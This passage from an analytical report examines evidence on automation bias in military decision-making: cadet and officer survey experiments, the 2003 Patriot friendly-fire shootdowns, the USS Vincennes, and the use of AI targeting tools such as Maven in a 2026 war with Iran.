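The two pairs of figures almost certainly divide by different numbers of rounds, so the adjustment itself probably did not double the rates. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, which makes 1,180, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice. That gives about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 behind the 3.9 per cent. The lower figures therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed it into a mistake. The regression behind the higher figures covers only rounds with wrong advice, which were about half the total.

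| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Of these, rounds with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Times people followed the AI into a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | 7.8 per cent | 18.0 per cent |
| Adjusted rate published by Kahn and colleagues | 8.3 per cent | 18.2 per cent |

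Dividing by the rounds with wrong advice gives almost the same rates as the adjusted ones, so the adjustment made little difference. The higher pair of rates is also more useful, because it estimates *b*, the share of wrong advice that people follow. However, the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes, and the published 95 per cent interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

Even the higher rates probably understate how often people gave way to wrong advice from the AI. The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted only people who were right to begin with. Someone who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for a hostile one got advice that matched the mistake. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the young public 52 per cent. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times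 for the cadets and 414 times for the public. The cadets would then have given way about 10 per cent of the time and the public about 35 per cent, a wider gap than Kahn and colleagues published.

The same feature of the task undermines the figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following the AI only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it therefore seems to have been counted as rejecting good advice.

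Most of the 229 cases of aversion that the researchers recorded among cadets must have been cases in which cadets were right and kept their answers. These cases came from about 258 rounds with right advice. If the AI had contradicted the cadet in all 229, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine rounds out of ten, but in practice they were right in more than three out of four.

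The published counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusions that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias and that cadets were as averse as the public. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but agreeing with the AI is not aversion.

If participants' first answers were as accurate as their practice scores, the AI correctly contradicted cadets about 59 times, and they accepted the correction about 29 times, or half. The public accepted about a fifth. Cadets would then be much less averse than the public, as Kahn and colleagues had predicted. But the timed rounds were harder than the practice. If both groups' first answers had been right 65 per cent of the time, cadets would have accepted 32 per cent of the corrections and the public 28 per cent. The researchers recorded every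 first answer, so they could settle the question without another survey.

### Why the cadets did better

Some of the gap between the groups may come from skill at recognising aircraft. As in the simulated drone strikes, people who doubt their own answers have good reason to defer to the AI, and the young public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing. If both groups thought that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, the public should have expected it to be right in about 79 per cent of disagreements, while the cadets should have expected only about 54 per cent.

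Practice scores had no clear effect in the regression, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. In the full sample of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with no correct practice answers changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect scores.

Knowledge of AI was the explanation that attracted most attention. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as good news about training, and noted that West Point had made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the academic year. The cadets did know more about AI. Of the 236, 33 answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the earlier survey. They were also more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than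 agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while considerably more of the public agreed than disagreed.

But the experiment did not vary training. Every cadet had been to West Point, and the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their education in AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot definitively prove that training made the difference. In their regression, neither a person's background in AI nor their attitudes to it predicted whether they followed wrong advice, so it provides no evidence that knowledge was responsible. Horowitz told Defense One that the result suggests training could work, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The academy could test the effect of training by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class about automation bias before the survey and the other half afterwards.

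The earlier survey gave some reason to expect knowledge to help. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret the peak as beginners' overconfidence, which wears off as people learn more. However, these rates include every change of answer, whether the AI corrected a mistake or caused one. An appendix offers better evidence that, among people who had done poorly during practice, accurate use of AI advice rose with background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

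The surveys also differ in date and country. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is fair for the recognition task, but three years of chatbots making confident mistakes may well have changed how people treat AI advice. The researchers could compare the cadets with young Americans only, but fewer than 80 of the 702 would be American if they were spread evenly over nine countries.

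A low rate of changed answers is not the same as calibrated trust. The researchers picked right and wrong advice at random, so the AI was no more accurate than chance, and a cadet who ignored it completely would have made no commission errors. With a better tool, ignoring the advice would lead to more mistakes. If a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time and the AI is right 97 per cent of the time, a cadet who ignores it makes 20 more mistakes in every 100 decisions than one who always follows it.

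Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the adviser's description as a sign of calibration. It is usually sensible to prefer a tested tool, but in this experiment the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and commanders could respond similarly to an official claim that was true in testing but no longer holds at the front.

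### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have answered survey questions about AI, but the questions did not test whether the officers would spot bad advice. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The services will choose generals and admirals from among the officers these colleges educate, and most of the respondents were between 36 and 55.

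*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies several features of a described item at once to estimate the influence of each. Each officer read nine scenarios in which nine features changed at random, including the system's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, how many civilians it killed and soldiers it saved, and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

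Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a difference of less than half a point on the original scale. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. The officers did not care whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had it.

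Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was about 0.31 lower for systems that killed the most civilians than for those that killed the fewest. This drop is hard to interpret as lower confidence that a system would be right, because a weapon can do exactly what its users expect and still kill people they do not want to kill. The officers were probably reporting, at least partly, whether they approved of the system.

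It is also doubtful whether the answers concern advice to commanders. Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decision-making, but the officers read about Army forces adopting "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, for purposes that included strikes, intelligence collection and protection. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko describes the same survey as a study of working with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers draw on similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree could add scenarios about strategic decisions. Without such scenarios, the experiment is better evidence of which weapons officers would welcome than of whether they would accept a plan from a machine.

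Officers' support for military AI can differ from their trust in it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) describes another survey at the two colleges that month, which compared reactions to AI in tactical and strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. Officers' trust was lowest when machines oversaw strategic decisions, 18.8 per cent below the level in a group that read no such details. When machines oversaw tactical operations, officers' support exceeded their trust. Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting they doubt, because the services' new concepts depend on those methods.

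If so, an officer who would use the system under orders but expects it to fail might still give an approving answer. Similarly, some participants in the virtual mazes chose a robot that they did not say they trusted. A service that measured only support would overestimate its officers' trust.

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, examines the attitudes of people still in training and starts from the common assumption that young people will trust military AI. Kahn and colleagues, citing this work and Lushenko's survey of officers, describe the respondents as trusting AI in theory but conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says that the cadets could be trained to trust warfare directed by AI. Sparrow, a philosopher, warns on the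 same podcast against deferring to people because they grew up with digital technology, since being used to something can make people less critical of it. Henschke, another philosopher on the podcast, distinguishes trusting a system from the system deserving trust. A survey about imaginary weapons can measure only whether people trust them, because imaginary weapons have no record to show whether they deserve it.

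### What volunteering changes

The West Point cadets who completed the survey may treat AI differently from the 293 who did not. A tiny bonus for 12 minutes' work probably appeals most to conscientious cadets and those interested in the subject, and both groups may check the AI's advice more carefully than their classmates.

The volunteers followed about 7.8 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 18 per cent among the young public. If the cadets who did not take part had followed it as often as the young public, the rate for all 529 cadets would have been about 13.5 per cent. For the whole class to match the young public, the cadets who did not take part would have had to follow about 26 per cent of wrong advice, more than three times the volunteers' rate. Non-response could therefore account for some of the cadets' advantage, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

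Lushenko's samples are harder to assess. The conjoint survey produced nearly 100 usable responses from officers at the two colleges. Lushenko calls them a convenience sample, meaning people who were within reach, and not representative of the Army, the Navy or the military as a whole. Each officer gave nine ratings, for over 800 observations in all, which makes the averages more precise but doesn't make the officers more representative. They did answer consistently, agreeing with their earlier rating 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario at the end.

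Volunteers may also guess what the researchers hope to find. The cadets had spent a year at an academy whose official theme was humans and machines before the head of their course emailed them about the study. Over ten rounds they saw advisers labelled human or AI, tested or untested. Many could have guessed that the researchers wanted to know whether they would trust machines too much, and that a good officer would not. Lushenko expects the social pressure to give the approved answer to be strong in the armed forces, where leaders set the tone, but argues that conjoint surveys reduce it because so many features change at once that no single answer looks like the approved one.

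Participants' guesses about a study's purpose may affect their behaviour less than they affect their stated attitudes. A cadet who wants to look sceptical can easily disagree on a questionnaire that AI is more accurate than people, but still has only a few seconds to recognise an aircraft. However, the cadet could also keep a first answer more often in order to look sceptical, which would lower the rate of commission errors without improving judgement.

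Surveys also leave out most of the circumstances of a decision in war. The West Point cadets received their bonus for finishing, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A commander who approves a strike on a friendly aircraft has to live with the deaths and may face an inquiry. Responsibility might make commanders check more carefully. It might also make them more likely to follow the software, if they expect an inquiry to be harsher on someone who overruled it.

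Commanders also have staffs. An intelligence officer may know that the radar track came from a unit that has been misreporting all week, which is a better check than a second look at a silhouette. But each member of a staff may assume that someone else has checked. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also require people to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants, and propose experiments with teams to study this. A survey of individuals would not detect such a fault, because it would lie with the organisation.

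The experiments also leave out fatigue. Lushenko says the war-college survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a crisis. The seven-second limit at West Point put cadets under some time pressure, but a rested student hurrying for a few minutes is in a different state from an officer on a third night with little sleep.

### Cadets in place of commanders

Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are suitable subjects because the Army draws many of its senior leaders from West Point and because cadets, unlike the public, have had military training. The average cadet in the survey was about 23 and would soon be a second lieutenant. A brigade commander has typically served about 20 years longer and has seen many pieces of equipment perform worse than promised.

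Lushenko reports that nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities, completed the same survey in November 2023 that the war-college officers had taken. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. A commander's staff that used cadets' answers to predict how colonels would treat an AI system would therefore overestimate the colonels' trust. Both groups were volunteers giving their attitudes to weapons described in a survey, so the comparison does not show which group would make more commission errors.

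Cadets' results are more relevant to a young officer in an air-defence crew than to a general choosing between courses of action, who has hours rather than seconds to decide and whose plan may have no single right answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft recognition partly because relatively junior personnel do it, and argued that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The West Point practice scores cast doubt on that, since cadets got 77 per cent right and young members of the public got 52 per cent. But the argument does apply to cadets, who will soon be lieutenants.

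A randomised experiment answers many doubts about volunteers because it compares them with one another, so they need not resemble the whole army. Chance decided when a cadet read that the adviser had finished its testing, so keen and indifferent cadets read that description equally often. Who signed up therefore cannot explain why cadets changed their answers more often after reading it.

The description made the volunteers 3.9 percentage points more likely to change their answers. If it had no effect on the 293 absent cadets, the average effect across the whole class of 529 would still be a rise of about 1.7 points. That average would be zero only if the description made the absent cadets about 3 points less likely to change their answers, and it is hard to see why it would.

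This reply applies only to comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Nobody assigned young people at random to West Point or a civilian university, so the reply does not cover the finding that cadets follow wrong advice less often than the public. Nor does it rule out the effect of participants guessing what the researchers want, because a cadet who notices that the descriptions vary may respond accordingly.

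The effect of describing the adviser as thoroughly tested also differed between groups. The description nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers, made almost no difference among young members of the public, and raised the rate in the full sample of 9,000. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a claim about testing influences West Point cadets, but weaker evidence about colonels, who may have learned from earlier equipment that such claims can mean little.

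## Patriot crews in training, in tests and in combat

The crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, went to war in Iraq in 2003 after years of hearing that they could trust their equipment. Within two weeks they shot down two friendly aircraft. No other case lets researchers compare as fully how crews relied on the same system in training, tests and combat. Much of this account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns.

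### The two firing modes

Patriot's radar detects an object in the sky, and its software classifies it, for example as a friendly aircraft or a hostile missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for acting on this classification. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it will launch if the operator is distracted and does nothing. Semi-automatic mode is closer to a decision-support system, because a person has to accept the software's classification before the system fires.

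Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken launch would have mattered little. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley's team studied Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984 and found the automatic mode "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

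### How crews came to trust the system

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step. The Army was proud of Patriot after the war, and according to Hawley that pride led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

Patriot's success in the Gulf War was itself disputed, and Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) reviewed the long public argument over it in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. In one case a timing error in the software let a Scud through to an American barracks, where it killed 28 soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that specialists knew of the error and had already written a fix. Combat, like exercises, can therefore leave crews trusting the system too much if nobody tells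 them how often it was right.

Hawley warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but without success. The Army then cut training for Patriot crews and staffed the crews with less experienced people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes training that consisted largely of drills, which convinced crews that they were ready for combat because they were good at the routines. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

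Before the war, several operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets. In an exercise in March 2000, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. But the Army did not account for these errors in its training or procedures. It assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes, and Hawley writes that nobody tested this assumption. The testers had some idea of *p*, the share of the machine's judgements that were right, but no idea of *b*, the share of wrong judgements that crews would accept.

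### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened to the second one.

1. The pilot began to descend towards the base. A Patriot battery was watching the area for ballistic missiles.
2. The battery's software compared the aircraft's flight path with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. These criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.
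3. The operators saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.
5. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and had a poor picture of the air around them.
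6. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both men in the Tornado died.

This was a commission error, apparently one that a person approved. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the mistaken classification. It is less clear whether the crew showed automation bias, because the unanswered query was consistent with the symbol.

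The best contrary evidence was outside the van, where nearly everything in the sky was friendly. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war, and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war.

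Those numbers can make a warning much less reliable in war than in training, even if the software works equally well in both. If the software recognised every real missile and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones over 41,000 flights, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A drill with nine missiles and 90 friendly flights would produce a false alarm about once in 110 runs. A crew that trained on such drills would learn that a missile warning is practically always right, and would trust the warnings far too much on its first day in Kuwait. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has urged the Army to test Patriot during large exercises with many types of aircraft, and the recommendation was still open in 2017.

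How much the crew's trust mattered depends partly on how long they had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. If they had a minute, they could have held fire, and the habit of firing early would have caused the shootdown, but ten seconds would have left little time for anyone's judgement.

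### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. About ten days later, this precaution contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18.

Ding explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters saw such a track and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile used its own seeker to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile,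 found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

Nobody in this sequence accepted a recommendation to fire, so a trial that counted how often operators approve wrong advice would have missed the error. Crews are also unlikely to have rehearsed the standby procedure, since commanders had improvised it a few days before. The main operational test before the war would not have shown the false tracks either, because they occurred only with several radars. DOT&E reports that the test had only one flight simulator and could test one battery at a time.

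The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned what harm would have come from trusting the system so little.

### When tests leave the script

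The Army responded with new software, a command post with a better view of the air battle, and training that included incidents like those of 2003. It tested these changes with a Patriot unit in 2006 while Hawley's team observed. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the intended standards. During the test, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and Hawley judged that such incidents and the conditions leading to them were still far too frequent.

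In 2017, Hawley reported that the same kinds of incident still occurred when the Army tested new versions of the software, especially when events did not go as planned and operators faced situations they had not seen before or trained for.

The Patriot tests are more direct evidence about scripting than anything from Millennium Challenge, because the same crews used the same software on and off the script. They managed while events followed the script, but made errors like those in the war when events departed from it. A scripted test would therefore have given officials a more favourable picture of the crews than combat did, and an unscripted one was more accurate.

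Hawley does not publish how many errors crews made on and off the script, and off-script events were probably harder for reasons besides being unfamiliar. Testers could isolate the effect of unfamiliarity by giving the same confusing situation to crews who had rehearsed it and crews who had not, much as researchers did with the airline pilots described in the section on simulators.

The test office's annual reports support Hawley on the main point. DOT&E found that in ground tests in 2009, Patriot misclassified some targets, engaged some it should have left alone and failed to engage others it should have attacked. In its 2013 report, DOT&E judged that training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements, as had been the case in the two previous user tests. The latest result may be worse than the Army's average because the unit had lost many of its experienced operators to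 deploying units just before the test, though a wartime battery may have the same problem.

In the 2017 test Patriot hit all five of its live targets, yet DOT&E repeated that operators' training was inadequate for complex engagements. It also again asked for target launches that crews did not know about in advance, within longer periods of waiting. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew that expects a target that afternoon does not go through the long boredom, and laboratory work on complacency suggests that attention fails during such periods.

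Hawley also found that the testers treated operators' performance as secondary and assessed it mostly with questionnaires. He objects that operators new to a system do not know what they are missing, so their opinions cannot reveal it.

### Individual fault, training or software

In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand from a general for the officer who gave the order, because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and doubts that the crew even knew it had engaged an aircraft. Similar errors occurred in later tests with different people at the screens, which also counts against individual fault as the main explanation.

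The board blamed the Army as well as the individual, criticising its "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and saying that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley agrees, and stresses that the crews did what they had learned to do. On this view, their trust came from the institution, and a better-trained crew would have relied on the machine more selectively.

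Ding, a political scientist, looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. The contractor wrote Patriot's software to fixed requirements, and soldiers could comment only near the end, when changes were expensive. Operators inherited problems that people had known about for years, such as unreliable identification of friendly aircraft. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better in 2003, because crews had so little time and information to overrule the system.

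If Ding is right, Patriot provides weaker evidence about trust, since even a crew with perfectly calibrated trust might have fired. That seems true of the F/A-18, where the main causes were a false track and an obscure interaction between settings. The argument is less convincing for the Tornado, if the crew had a minute and waiting would probably have corrected the classification. The two accounts are not really opposed, though. Hawley also complains that the Army evaluates its systems too late to change them, and Ding relies on Hawley's work for much of the Patriot case.

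### USS Vincennes

Combat can also lead people to act against a machine that is right. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The ship's Aegis system, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. But the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared, the ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

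Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as a bias against the automation, made worse by extreme stress. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A crew that expects an attack may see one whatever the display shows, and it would not have that expectation in a routine simulator session.

Ding's account complicates this reading. The Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an engineer with combat experience had argued fiercely for such an indicator. Operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads, and one of them may have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude. There is also evidence that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who looked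 up the old number would have seen a descending aircraft.

If that is what happened, the crew member believed the system's answer but had unknowingly asked about the wrong aircraft, which would not be algorithm aversion. So the Vincennes case shows that a crew under stress can act against correct information in its own system, but it is uncertain whether anyone consciously rejected that information.

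Aegis had also gone through undemanding tests. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that crews in sea trials could predict the direction, timing and type of the next attack, partly because other aircraft left the area shortly before it. The auditors finished their interviews by March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight did not affect what people told them.

### The Army and the Navy

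Patriot and Aegis have comparable levels of automation, but the US Army and Navy taught their crews to use them differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two cases to show how an organisation can build automation bias into its routines or guard against it.

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| System selects targets and a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
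| System fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Official preference | A 2002 manual made automatic mode the default | Doctrine favoured decisions by people |
| People involved | Two operators in a van | Several qualified sailors, who could identify aircraft by hand even in automatic settings |
| Training | React quickly, engage early, trust the system | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty |

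The comparison shows the risk of applying one unit's results to another. If a trial had found that a Navy crew questioned the machine, the Army would have learned little from it about Patriot, even though the software did much the same job. The same is true when one headquarters tests an AI planning tool under its own standing orders and another headquarters then receives it.

The comparison between the Army and the Navy cannot prove that doctrine caused the difference in trust. The Army had good reason to rely on automation because ballistic missiles left seconds for a decision, and a Patriot control van holds fewer people who might question what the screen shows than a cruiser does. The Navy's 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. The manual was also less cautious than it sounds, because it told sailors to assume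 that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft gave no correct reply.

The Army later showed that an organisation can change how much its crews rely on a system. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent to each engagement. The Army also began to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But it was slower to lengthen training or to keep people in the job long enough to become experts, and Weapon Safe helps only if the operator knows when to refuse consent.

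### How much two shootdowns can show

US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in combat in 2003, two of them against friendly aircraft. Treated as a random sample, these engagements are compatible with a true friendly-fire rate of anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even with the friendly-fire losses over Kuwait in 2026, covered in the next section, there are too few cases to estimate a rate for any particular kind of crew or setting.

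The record also omits wrong classifications that operators noticed and ignored, and includes only those that ended in a launch. There may have been many such omissions, since pilots complained that Patriot radars often locked on to them. If crews rejected 30 false alarms and accepted one, they were far less deferential than the shootdowns suggest. Estimating *b* would require the Army to publish how often the software was wrong and what the crew did each time.

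Hindsight also affects the explanations, because earlier warnings look obvious once an aircraft has crashed, and Hawley had been giving warnings for years. The 1992 paper is less open to this problem because it came before the events. One of the Army's investigators told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But Hawley says that researchers can predict the kinds of error people will make with a machine, and are poor at predicting when the errors will happen or how many there will be.

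Finally, Patriot applied fixed rules to radar tracks. Once investigators knew that its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, engineers could tighten them. Nobody can list the conditions under which a language model will write a plan with a hidden mistake. A staff officer also has advantages that the Patriot crews lacked, including hours to decide instead of seconds and a tool that can explain its proposal, although a fluent explanation may persuade the officer to accept a bad plan. The rates and particular errors of 2003 therefore do not carry over to AI advisers.

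The assumption behind the failure, that a person at the controls will catch the software's mistakes, does carry over. The Army relied on it for years without testing it, and Major General Claude's assurance about the DASH tools also depends on it.

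## Evidence from wars in which commanders used AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave a similar assurance in a video on 11 March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. He said that AI tools were turning work that used to take hours or even days into seconds, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were always in the loop, according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

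These statements describe who has the authority to approve a strike, but how much that person relies on AI depends on what they do before approving it. Cooper did not say how long officers spent on each recommendation, what they compared it with or how many they turned down. An officer who studies recent satellite images for half an hour and one who signs at once have both made the final decision. Witnesses raised this problem with Congress in September, arguing that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

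### Maven in the war with Iran

Central Command's main AI tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using software to sort through drone video. The system now combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action. Since late 2024 Maven has included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which scans and summarises documents.

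While officers planned the attack, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could still have checked them, because officers can review many targets at once and had prepared many of these before the war. The United States had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades and added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. Legal advisers review each target, and a three-star commander usually approves it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that reviewers normally look over preselected targets again in the last 24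 to 48 hours before a strike.

The pace of the strikes is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people checked them. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that the timing of human judgement is becoming the central question of command. A careful judgement made years earlier is little use if the building has changed since. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that, because of the campaign's speed and scale, older targets may not have been rechecked.

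### What Maven's exercises measured

Maven's best-known result before the war came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using the software matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Like the DASH results, this measures how much a team can produce, but not how often it approved a wrong target.

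The share of wrongly approved targets could depend heavily on whether analysts judge Maven's suggestions independently. Air Force Times put Maven's pre-war accuracy at about 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures may describe an older version of the software, but if they applied to a list of 100 suggested targets, 40 would be wrong. Analysts who judged each target independently, with 84 per cent accuracy, would approve about 50 of the correct targets and 6 of the wrong ones, so about 11 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong. If they accepted the whole list, 40 per cent would be wrong.

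The corps also measured a different task from the one that went wrong in Iran. It worked on urgent targets, which a staff has to find and strike quickly. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly uses AI for such unknown or moving targets, whereas fixed sites come from lists that people compiled years earlier, so a good result with a moving missile launcher is weak evidence about targeting a building whose use has changed.

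The small staff that was an achievement in exercises may also have been a weakness in wartime. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of targets passing through the database could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for keeping it up to date. Central Command was bringing in more analysts to check targets as conditions changed. In an exercise, the organisers can give accurate records to a team of 20, which then does not need the hundreds of other people who might have noticed an error.

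### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base, but walls had separated it from the base for about ten years, and the school had its own website.

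The Pentagon opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, as OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. AP (2026) reported that there was no final public accounting by early July, and the Pentagon had still not published the findings by late October. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

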